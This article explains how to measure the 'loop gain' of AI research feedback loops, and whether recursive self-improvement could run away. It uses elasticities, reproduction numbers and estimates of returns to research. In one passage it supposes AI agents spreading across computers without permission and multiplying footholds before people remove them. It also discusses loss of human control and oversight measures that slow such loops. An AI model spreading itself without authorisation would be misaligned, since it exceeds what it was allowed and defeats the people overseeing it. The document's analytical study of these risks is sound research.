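# Would AI feedback loops run away? Measuring loop gain and the constraints that hold it down

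## What loop gain is and why the threshold is one

In an AI feedback loop, an improvement in what AI systems can do leads, through research, money or machinery, to further improvement. AI companies already have their models write code and run experiments for the next models, so some loop of this kind exists. Loop gain measures the loop's strength, and is roughly the share of a change that comes back after one trip around the loop. If the gain is below one, the loop multiplies progress by a fixed factor and then adds nothing more. Many accounts of sudden AI progress, or of humans losing control of AI, assume a gain above one, where each improvement can lead to a larger one.

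### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The best-known version of the idea is in his later paper. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

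The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines. If people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and so can the machine it designs. If each machine does so, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

That much follows, but it doesn't imply an explosion, because a sequence can rise at every step and still gain little overall. Suppose the first machine is 8 per cent better than its designers, the second 4 per cent better than the first, the third 2 per cent better than the second, and so on, halving each time. Every machine improves on its parent, but none gets more than about 17 per cent above the starting point. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to another that is at least proportional, so a designer that is 10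 per cent better must produce successors that are at least 10 per cent better in turn. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, according to *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary.

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the premise belongs to a family of scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper adds that Chalmers supports the premise only briefly. The summary also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. This comparison is suggestive at most, because nobody can measure how many times more intelligent one system is than another, and because transistors are raw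 material for a mind and so a poor stand-in for a designer.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes a more everyday case against the premise. A firm that spends $10 million a year on making widgets pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than sixteen years to recover the investment. Research raises profit and profit can pay for more research, but the return is far too small for the loop to drive itself. The essay also mentions teachers, who teach other teachers, and computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Neither loop ran away. These cases show that the existence of a loop isn't evidence of an explosion. They don't settle whether AI's loop is equally weak, because in none of them does the product take over all the research.

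### The amplifier

A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start and enlarges the original change. A standard example is the howl of a microphone too near its own loudspeaker. A balancing loop also returns to its start but shrinks the original change, as when a thermostat turns down the heating in a room that has become too warm.

Take a change of size 1 and let a fraction g of it return on each pass. The first return adds g, the next adds g times g, and so on:

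total = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

After n returns, the sum equals (1 − gⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − g). If g is between zero and one, gⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total approaches 1/(1 − g). A g of 0.5 doubles the original change, and a g of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If g is exactly one, every pass adds as much as the original change, so the total grows without limit. Above one, every pass adds more than the last, and 1/(1 − g) no longer gives the total. At a g of 1.5, for example, it gives −2, even though every term in the sum is positive. The same sum describes balancing loops, where g is negative. At a g of −0.5, the change ends up at two-thirds of its original size.

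A loop can therefore matter a good deal even when its gain is well below one. Its effect also gets harder to estimate as the gain approaches one. An error of 0.05 in g changes the total from 2 to 2.2 when g is 0.50, but from 10 to 20 when g is 0.90.

The quantities in a real loop have different units, such as points on a test of AI ability, researchers and dollars, so we can't say what fraction of one comes back as another. Economists avoid this problem by using elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. Percentages have no units, so the elasticities of successive links can be multiplied together. If a loop's links have elasticities of 0.8, 0.5 and 1.5, a 1 per cent increase comes back as a 0.6 per cent increase.

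Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this to AI research, and their loop needs a few terms:

- Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute (the amount of computation that goes into training a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computation, efficiency has doubled.
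- Research effort is one index that combines human researchers, AI working on research, and compute for experiments.
- The return to research is the long-run percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency per one per cent growth in research effort.

Better models add to research effort, more effort raises algorithmic efficiency, and greater efficiency produces better models. The loop gain is the product of the elasticities in this loop divided by the drag from diminishing returns, the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. Two measures from the empirical literature are relevant to these links. Uplift is the factor by which AI use raises the output of a person or research team. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

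When elasticities are constant, the amplifier formula also applies to growth rates. For example, a loop gain of 0.5 doubles the steady rate at which outside inputs such as staff and chips would increase algorithmic efficiency on their own.

Terminology varies between papers, and the threshold depends on the definition used. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues use "loop gain" for the product of two elasticities, excluding the return to research, so the threshold is one only if the return to research is also one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which the research frontier "hardens" and calls the result a recursive reproduction number, which serves as a loop gain.

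### Three things called runaway

Writers use "runaway" for at least three different events. Each has a threshold of one, which is probably why writers so often switch between them in published claims.

| What grows | Familiar case | What has to exceed one | Exactly at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change, from pass to pass | Microphone and loudspeaker | The fraction g that returns on each pass | Every pass adds the same amount |
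| A stock, exponentially | Epidemic | The reproduction number | The number of cases holds steady |
| The growth rate itself | AI research that speeds up AI research | The loop gain, in percentages | Growth is exponential |

If each person infected in an epidemic infects two others within a week and then recovers, the weekly count goes 1, 2, 4, 8. The count doubles every week, so the growth rate stays constant even as the total rises. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents (programs that act on computers by themselves) if they spread without permission. Their reproduction number is the average number of new footholds each foothold creates before someone removes it.

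Cunningham and colleagues apply a stricter test to research. They ask how much the pace of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent and outside inputs, such as people and chips, stay fixed. If the pace rises by less than 1 per cent, the growth rate falls and progress fizzles out. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential. If it rises by more, the acceleration is self-sustaining: the growth rate keeps rising as efficiency rises, with no increase in outside inputs.

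So exponential growth is well above the threshold for an epidemic but exactly at the threshold for research. An exponential rise in AI capability does not show that the research gain is above one, because more staff and more chips may account for all of it. Burtsev makes the general point that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has crossed its threshold, because heavy investment can produce fast progress below it, and a loop just above it may at first amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

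The "small change that grows" is the most ambiguous of the three, because whether a change grows can depend on whether it is measured in units or in per cent. Suppose two laboratories follow the same law of growth and one is 1 per cent ahead. If growth is exponential, the lead increases in absolute terms but stays at 1 per cent. The percentage lead widens only if the growth rate rises with the level. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage changes, so in his model a small change grows under the same condition that makes the growth rate rise. He adds that this amplification does not by itself imply indefinite growth.

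Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) retells a toy model with this property by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers double computing speed in two years, the doubled speed lets them do it again in one year, then in half a year, and the waiting times add up to 2/(1 − ½), or four years. Ord adds that the growth rate can keep rising without capabilities ever becoming infinite. In the usual equation, the pace of improvement is proportional to the current level A raised to a power r, and any r above one makes A infinite at a definite date. If the pace is instead proportional to A times its logarithm, A outgrows every exponential but always stays finite. Infinity is also impossible if each trip around the loop takes some minimum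 time, as it surely does when a trip means training a new model. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become infinite, and for most practical purposes the concern is a rising growth rate.

### The brakes, and why the gain is a crux

Research has diminishing returns because the easier improvements tend to come first and later ones take more effort. Compute and physical limits weaken a link when one input runs short. How much they weaken it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input caps output. Through detection and oversight, people may notice what a loop is doing and then slow it, stop it or remove the agents that carry it. Chalmers allowed for such intervention by adding "absent defeaters" to his premises and counting active prevention as a defeater. Ord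 lists forms that prevention could take in AI research, including monthly limits on capability growth, enforced pauses and bans on certain approaches.

Slowing a loop doesn't necessarily lower its gain. In Burtsev's simplest model, extra money or researchers speed up every part of the process equally, so they raise the pace without changing the gain. By the same logic, a budget cut slows the loop but doesn't lower its gain. Human review of AI-written research can lower the gain because it is part of the loop. If reviewers can't keep up, less of what the AI contributes reaches the next model.

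The size of the gain is a crux, meaning that a different answer would change the conclusion. At a gain of 0.6, AI assistance makes progress 2.5 times as fast as growth in people and chips alone would, and progress slows once those inputs stop growing. At 1.2, progress would keep speeding up even if the number of staff and chips stayed fixed. Someone who expects the second case has to plan for much less warning. Cunningham and colleagues point out that sudden increases in capability leave less time to set up technical and social safeguards. Ord points out that bigger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of intermediate systems. Cunningham and colleagues call estimating and tracking the gain "arguably the most important empirical exercise" for judging whether self-sustaining acceleration will occur.

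Elasticities change, so a gain above one today may fall below one after a short spurt. Even a gain of 0.9, if it lasted, would mean a tenfold multiplier, which many institutions would find fast.

### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

Most people call the research loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a label that blurs nearly all of these distinctions. A note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two of its co-authors at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, lists the ways people use the term. According to the note, everyone agrees that RSI refers to feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the web forum LessWrong use the term for any such feedback. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth.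 Favaro and Clark, writing for the AI company Anthropic, reserve it for full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

Even individual authors use "RSI" in more than one sense. Clark, quoted by Cunningham, separates a "maximalist" RSI, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity merely gets a compounding speed-up. Ord applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fade. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that related terms such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" conflate "fundamentally different ambitions".

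The definitions of RSI differ widely in the gain they require. "Any feedback" requires only a gain above zero, so an announcement that RSI has begun may be true at a gain of 0.1. Super-exponential growth from the loop alone requires a gain above one. Full autonomy doesn't imply any particular gain, because a system that builds its successor unaided can still face returns that diminish so steeply that each generation adds less than the one before. Good's argument leaves this possibility open. A high gain doesn't require autonomy either. On Burtsev's account, people can stay in the loop and pass most of the improvement along if they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently. Because the definitions differ so much, the METR researchers stopped using RSI as a technical term and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

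## Drawing the loop and deriving the condition for runaway

Whether the feedback is strong enough depends on which quantities feed into which, and how strongly. Cunningham and colleagues draw a diagram in which each quantity in AI research is a node, an arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity. Multiplying and adding these elasticities gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

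### Multiply along a path, add across paths

The diagram starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The diagram has three nodes: research labour, algorithmic efficiency, and the pace of algorithmic improvement. The pace is a flow, the amount of efficiency gained per year. Efficiency is a stock, which accumulates these gains. The two need separate nodes because, if they shared one, "efficiency raises efficiency" could mean either that a higher level speeds up further gains or only that gains add to the level.

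Both labour and the existing level of efficiency affect the pace, and the second effect closes a loop with no AI in it. Earlier discoveries can make the next one easier, as a good software library does, or they can use up the easy ideas. The elasticity of this arrow is the self-elasticity, s. If s is 0.2, a 1 per cent higher level of efficiency raises the pace by 0.2 per cent with the same staff.

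AI adds a second path from the level back to the pace. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute (elasticity c). A more capable model adds to research effort (elasticity u). More effort raises the pace (elasticity e). The procedure is then:

1. Draw the nodes and arrows, and mark which quantities accumulate.
2. Give each arrow its elasticity, with the other inputs to the same node fixed.
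3. Multiply the elasticities along each path from the level of efficiency to its pace.
4. Add the products.

total elasticity = s + e × u × c

With the invented values c = 2, u = 0.4, e = 0.6 and s = 0.2, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, which raises effort by 0.8 per cent, which raises the pace by 0.48 per cent. The direct arrow adds 0.2 per cent, so the total elasticity is 0.68.

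The threshold is one because a growth rate is the pace divided by the level. In the example the level rises by 1 per cent and the pace by only 0.68 per cent, so the growth rate falls by about 0.32 per cent. The table shows how the growth rate changes over time if the total elasticity and outside inputs stay fixed and efficiency starts out growing at a continuous rate of 1 per year, which would multiply it by 2.7 in a year if the rate held.

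| Total elasticity | Effect of 1 per cent more efficiency on the growth rate | Growth rate after 1 year | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls 0.5 per cent | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Rises 0.5 per cent | 2 | 4 |

In the bottom row, the formula gives an infinite growth rate after two years. Since every trip around the loop takes some minimum time, the formula has to fail before then.

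The runaway condition applies to algorithmic efficiency, and only the capabilities that help with AI research are part of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities "narrow" and those that matter to the rest of the economy "broad". An arrow runs from efficiency to the broad capabilities, but none runs back. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, and each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capability by 0.3 per cent, perhaps because data for practical tasks is scarce. The relevant sum for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so algorithms would improve at an accelerating rate while growth in broad capability slowed.

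### The three factors

Subtract s from both sides of the condition and divide by 1 − s, and it becomes:

loop gain = [e/(1 − s)] × u × c > 1

This step requires s to be below one. Otherwise algorithmic progress would sustain itself, or accelerate, without any help from AI.

The first factor, e/(1 − s), is the return to research. Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate. Rising effort pushes up the growth rate of efficiency, the rising level of efficiency pulls it down, and the growth rate settles where the two cancel:

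e × growth of effort = (1 − s) × growth of efficiency

In the long run, efficiency grows by e/(1 − s) per cent for every 1 per cent growth in effort. Researchers can estimate this first factor by dividing the historical growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, without separating e from s. Cunningham and colleagues caution that this method is exact only while growth is steady, and they don't expect growth to stay steady if the feedback becomes strong.

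The second factor, u, is the response of research effort to capability. In its note on the paper, METR (2026) identifies the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, which depends on u, as the most uncertain relationship in the model. The third factor, c, is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and it is easier to estimate. If doubling efficiency has the same effect on capability as doubling training compute, c equals the response of capability to training compute, which researchers can estimate by comparing models trained with different amounts of compute.

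Capability has no natural unit, so u and c mean little separately. Squaring a capability score, for example, makes a given improvement twice as large in percentage terms, which doubles c and halves u but leaves their product unchanged. Multiplying an estimate of u on one scale by an estimate of c on another gives a meaningless number.

Unlike the general diagram, the three-factor form also assumes that an extra 1 per cent of research effort has the same effect wherever it comes from, because it combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one index of effort. This assumption allows forecasts about AI research to draw on decades of data on human research. If AI turns out to be good mainly at the kinds of improvement that run out soonest, the historical return will overstate the return to AI research.

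In the example, the return to research is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the loop gain is 0.75 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.6, compared with a total elasticity of 0.68. The two measures always cross one at the same point, but they can be far apart elsewhere. With s at −3 and a path product of 3.6, the total elasticity is 0.6 while the loop gain is 0.9. Anyone comparing published estimates needs to know which measure each author calculated.

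Ord describes a special case in which AI does all the research and each AI researcher is as good as a human one. The number of AI researchers is then the available compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so 1 per cent more efficiency means 1 per cent more researchers. The product of the second and third factors, u × c, is therefore exactly one, and the loop gain equals the return to research. Ord points out that this case includes growth in the number of AI researchers but not in their intelligence. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

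### What a gain below one does

If outside inputs keep growing, the equation for steady growth also gives the multiplier. Effort now grows for two reasons: people and chips add to it from outside, and better AI adds u × c per cent for every 1 per cent growth in efficiency. Substituting both into the equation, with G for the loop gain:

growth of efficiency = return to research × outside growth of effort + G × growth of efficiency

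Collecting the two efficiency terms gives:

growth of efficiency = return to research × outside growth of effort / (1 − G)

Without the AI path, growth would equal the return to research times the outside growth of effort. The AI path multiplies this growth by 1/(1 − G), which is 2.5 in the example. G must be the loop gain, because using the total elasticity of 0.68 would wrongly give 3.1.

More training compute makes models more capable even if algorithms don't improve, and more capable models add to research effort. Growth in training compute therefore belongs among the outside inputs, weighted by its effect on capability and then by u. An analyst who leaves it out will attribute to the loop some progress that came from buying chips.

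The multiplier also takes time to have its full effect. Suppose effort from outside doubles every year, e is 0.5, and a loop gain of 0.5 suddenly appears. The growth rate starts at half its new long-run value and takes about six years to reach nine-tenths of it. With a gain of 0.9, it starts at a tenth and takes nearly thirteen years. The growth rate rises throughout, even though the gain is below one, so an observer could easily mistake a strong but subcritical loop for a runaway one. If the outside inputs stopped growing, the growth rate would begin to fall, as in the table's first row, which would show that the loop was subcritical.

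### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev arrives at the same threshold by asking whether a small disturbance to a system in motion grows or dies away. He measures research capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at fixed prices. His capability score is the logarithm of the cost reduction, averaged over the tasks.

In his model, an improvement in capability affects the pace of progress in two opposing ways. It makes research more productive, but only part of this potential gain gets through testing, integration and training to the next system. That part is the realised gain, b. The improvement also uses up opportunities, which makes direct research less productive at a rate called the hardening, h. The recursive reproduction number is R = b/h, and the threshold is R = 1. If the potential gain is 1.2 and hardening is 0.8, R is 0.75 when half the gain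 reaches the next system and 1.125 when three-quarters does. Better testing and integration could therefore take a laboratory past the threshold even if its models were no cleverer.

With no delay in the loop, R is the loop gain. To see this, measure algorithmic efficiency on Burtsev's logarithmic scale, where the pace of progress is simply its growth rate. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency changes the growth rate by b − h per cent in his model. In the diagram it changes the growth rate by s + e × u × c − 1 per cent. The feedback through AI is b in one and e × u × c in the other. What remains is −h in one and s − 1 in the other, so h = 1 − s, and

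R = b/h = (e × u × c)/(1 − s)

The "one minus" is there because the growth rate is a percentage. When s is zero, discoveries come at the same absolute pace as before, but each gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level, so hardening is one. In the running example, b is 0.48, h is 0.8 and R is 0.6.

The two separate derivations agree, which makes an algebra mistake less likely. Their agreement adds no evidence about AI, because both start from the same assumption that feedback works against diminishing returns.

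### Delay leaves the threshold alone and limits the speed

Burtsev's model includes something the diagram lacks: an improvement takes time to come back. A new method has to go into a training run, and the resulting model has to pass its tests and reach the researchers before it can help them. If this takes τ years, and progress currently runs at pace v, a small lead over the expected path grows at a rate k that satisfies:

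k = v × (b × e^(−kτ) − h)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The equation includes the term e^(−kτ) because what returns today depends on the lead τ years ago, when it was smaller. At the threshold the lead neither grows nor shrinks, so k is zero, the term equals one, and the equation reduces to b = h. Since neither τ nor v appears in this condition, a slower development cycle or a bigger budget doesn't change the threshold.

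Above the threshold, delay matters a great deal. Rearranging the equation gives:

e^(kτ) × (1 + k/(v × h)) = R

When the lead is growing, the bracket is greater than one, so e^(kτ) must be less than R, which means k must be less than ln(R)/τ. However fast research runs, each trip around the loop can multiply the lead by at most R. With R at 1.5 and a delay of half a year, k must be below 0.81 per year, and a lead of 1 per cent takes at least ten months to grow to 2 per cent.

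At ordinary research speeds, the lead takes longer to double. If it would shrink at a rate of 1 per year without feedback (v × h = 1), doubling takes about 28 months. At ten times the research pace, it takes about 12 months, and no further speedup can bring it below 10. Halving the delay would halve that minimum, so once research is fast, the length of a development cycle matters more than the number of people or chips. These doubling times apply to the lead, and capability as a whole may be growing much faster or slower.

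### More than one stock

Adding up the paths works when only one quantity accumulates. If hardware improves as well as software, or if revenue buys more chips, several quantities accumulate at once and each can speed up the others' growth. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derive a general condition for this case in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They consider feedback between fields of research and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research.

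An example with two fields, software and hardware, shows how it works. Suppose AI does all the research in both, and spending on chips is constant. The effective number of AI researchers is then software efficiency times calculations per dollar of hardware times spending, so a 1 per cent gain in either field adds 1 per cent to the effective number of researchers in both. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent more researchers raises the pace of improvement by 0.6 per cent in software and 0.5 per cent in hardware, and that the self-elasticity is zero in each.

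| | 1 per cent more software efficiency | 1 per cent more hardware efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.6 per cent | +0.6 per cent |
| Pace of hardware improvement | +0.5 per cent | +0.5 per cent |

Neither field runs away on its own. The total elasticity is 0.6 for software with hardware frozen, and 0.5 for hardware with software frozen. If software efficiency rises by 6 per cent and hardware efficiency by 5 per cent, the pace of software improvement rises by 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 per cent and the pace of hardware improvement by 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 per cent. In each field, the percentage rise in the pace of improvement is 1.1 times the initial percentage rise in efficiency.

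That factor of 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue. In any such table of positive elasticities, one mix of changes comes back in the same proportions, and the dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which that mix grows or shrinks. Davidson and colleagues' rule is that growth accelerates by itself when this number exceeds one. With a single stock, the table has one cell and the rule becomes the earlier condition on total elasticity.

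Cunningham and colleagues give a test for two stocks that doesn't require computing eigenvalues. The test measures how far each stock's effect on itself falls short of one, then multiplies the two shortfalls. If the result is smaller than the product of the two cross-effects, the combined system is above the threshold. Here the shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.20, and the cross-effects are 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30, so the system is above the threshold.

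With full automation and constant spending, the test simplifies further to whether the returns to research in the two fields add up to more than one. Here they are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. If AI did only half of the hardware research, the hardware row would fall to 0.25 and the eigenvalue to 0.85. Hardware also has a long delay, because chips with a better design have to be manufactured and installed before anyone can run AI on them. The delay would make the acceleration build up more slowly, but it would not lower the eigenvalue.

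Burtsev applies the same mathematics to competing laboratories. Each has its own reproduction number and gains from the others' advances through published findings, shared software, new hires and access to the same models. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each receives a transfer of 0.4 from the other, measured on the same scale, the dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, and the pair amplifies improvements although neither laboratory would alone. With transfers of 0.2, the eigenvalue is 0.9.

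The transfers have to form a loop. If one laboratory publishes everything and the other publishes nothing, the second benefits, but no improvement comes back to the first. One of the cross-effects is zero, so their product is zero, and the pair stays below the threshold however much the second laboratory learns. With many laboratories, small transfers are enough. Ten laboratories at 0.6 each would cross the threshold if every one received a little over 0.044 from each of the others.

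Burtsev's transfer values are illustrative, so his result shows what is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Even so, it means that if a company measures a gain of 0.7 in its own loop, the industry's gain could still be above one.

### Errors that change the answer

Estimates based on historical data can easily lead to counting the same path twice. If s is estimated from years in which researchers were already using AI tools, some of the apparent help from earlier discoveries came through AI, and adding e × u × c counts it again. Similarly, a return to research estimated from industry-wide progress already includes what laboratories learned from one another, so adding transfers between them would count that learning twice.

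Estimates also go wrong when they don't specify which inputs are held fixed. A laboratory might compare its research output before and after adopting a new model and credit the whole difference to the model, even though it also gave the model far more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. A before-and-after comparison over that period would combine the effect of better models with the effect of using them much more. Which inputs to fix also depends on the question. A gain of 0.8 with chips fixed and a gain of 1.1 when revenue is spent on more chips could both be correct for the same company.

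Full automation is not sufficient for runaway either. In the software and hardware example, returns of 0.5 and 0.4 would give an eigenvalue of 0.9 with no humans involved, which is too low for runaway. Automation can still raise the gain, because it removes the limit that scarce human labour places on the other inputs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the trend towards a system that builds its own successor as holding "given enough compute". That condition refers to an outside input, which a test of self-sustaining acceleration has to keep fixed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI that could do the research at the same cost as people from AI that does it, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people in the work.

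Loop gain depends on how much AI's uplift to research effort grows as models become more capable, not on how large the uplift already is. Suppose AI makes a team's research effort four times as large, and the next, more capable model also makes it four times as large. Progress is faster for a while, but u is zero at that point, and so is the loop gain. Suppose a second team's uplift is only 1.10, and a model 10 per cent more capable raises it to 1.21. Research effort has risen by 10 per cent for a 10 per cent rise in capability, so u is about one. With the other two factors at 0.75 and 2, the second team's loop gain is 1.5, which is above the threshold even though the team would report a much smaller benefit from AI than the first.

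## Estimating diminishing returns to research

The return to research has been measured for longer than the other two factors in the loop gain. Economists estimated it for whole economies and individual industries before anyone applied it to AI.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A single researcher takes two months to write the two papers that double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need one and a half months, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, where r is the return to research.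 The return is 0.63 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Analysts calculate the return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Both rates must be continuous, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.10, per year. Dividing the number of doublings in efficiency by the number in effort over the same period gives the same answer. If efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, the return is 1.5.

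The method gives the wrong answer when the growth rate of effort changes, because efficiency takes years to respond in full. With the earlier invented values e = 0.6 and s = 0.2, the true return is 0.75. If effort has long doubled every year, efficiency grows at 0.52. If laboratories then start tripling their effort every year, efficiency still grows at 0.52 at first, so the division gives 0.47. The estimate takes more than three and a half years to come within 5 per cent of the true value. If laboratories instead went from tripling to doubling, the division would at first give 1.19, which is above one although the true return is below one.

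### Adding up research effort

No laboratory publishes a figure for research effort, so analysts build its growth rate from the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

growth of effort = (share of people × growth in researchers) + (share of experiments × growth in experimental compute) + (share of AI inference × growth in inference compute)

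Spending shares can serve as estimates of elasticities if a laboratory allocates its budget well, because the last dollar spent on each input then produces the same amount of research. If the laboratory misjudges how much of each input it needs, the shares reflect its mistaken beliefs rather than the actual elasticities.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill worked through an example for OpenAI in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute 59 per cent of the total. Counting only research staff, and adding pay in shares and other research costs, raises this to about 75 per cent, so they settled on 67. Compute spending had grown at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85:

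growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

Effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew an estimated threefold a year, a log growth rate of about 1.1, which makes the return 0.96. The return would be 0.99 with a compute share of 59 per cent and 0.93 with a share of 75 per cent. The difference is small because the two inputs grew at similar rates.

The spending shares matter more when one input grows much faster than the others. The OpenAI example has no separate term for AI inference, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what any laboratory spends on it. Suppose inference averages 5 per cent of research spending over six months in which it grows 100-fold, while the other inputs grow at a rate that triples them in a year. Inference then adds 0.05 × 9.2 = 0.46 to the annual growth rate of effort, which rises to 1.50, or about 4.5-fold a year. If efficiency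 grows at a rate that triples it in a year, the measured return falls from 1 to 0.73. Part of that fall might not reflect diminishing returns, because efficiency would not yet have responded to the extra effort.

An alternative is to subtract the rise in input prices from the growth of total research spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index fits AI research, since compute gets rapidly cheaper and wages don't. Published spending figures also tend to be too broad. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in a November 2026 entry that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but these figures presumably include the cost of serving customers.

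Cunningham and colleagues assume for their own estimate that effort triples every year. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### From the whole economy to chess engines

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, established the usual approach to these studies, which is to compare the growth of output with the growth of research effort. It found a return of about 0.32 for the US economy, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* At that return, doubling the country's research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. Epoch's own replication gave a return of 0.25.

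Returns to research on computer chips have been far higher. Eth and Davidson cite earlier estimates by Davidson that put the return at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. This means that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing five to seven times. They add that these figures may be somewhat too high. Bloom and colleagues found that chip research, too, needs ever more effort to keep up steady progress, which is compatible with a high return. With e at 1 and s at 0.8, for example, each discovery makes the next one harder and the return is still 5. Chip progress didn't run away because the other factors in its loop gain were small.

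Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho extended the method to software in 2024. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each update improves its playing strength. They converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A return of one is only slightly more than one standard error away, so the data can't rule it out. The number of tests is also closer to a measure of experiments than of researchers, so we may learn little from the estimate about the effect of adding people.

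For other software they had much less data. They had only one average growth rate per field for output, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. With a single data point per field, they could only adjust a loose prior guess. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. All four exceed one, but none by a statistically significant margin. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentiles run from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result and concludes that the data don't provide strong evidence for runaway growth from software alone.

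### From 1.4 to a 60 per cent chance

Eth and Davidson started from the computer vision figure. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general, dividing typical efficiency gains of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in programmers and computer science graduates to get a return of 4. Allowing for improvements that the efficiency data miss, they guessed that the true value lies between 1 and 4. They then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips stops growing.

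Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned the guess into a sequence of explicit steps in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The paper is about what happens after AI has taken over all AI research.

| Step | Basis | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | Growth in efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
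| More efficient training also gives more capable models | Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity 2.5; they used 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | Judgement | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
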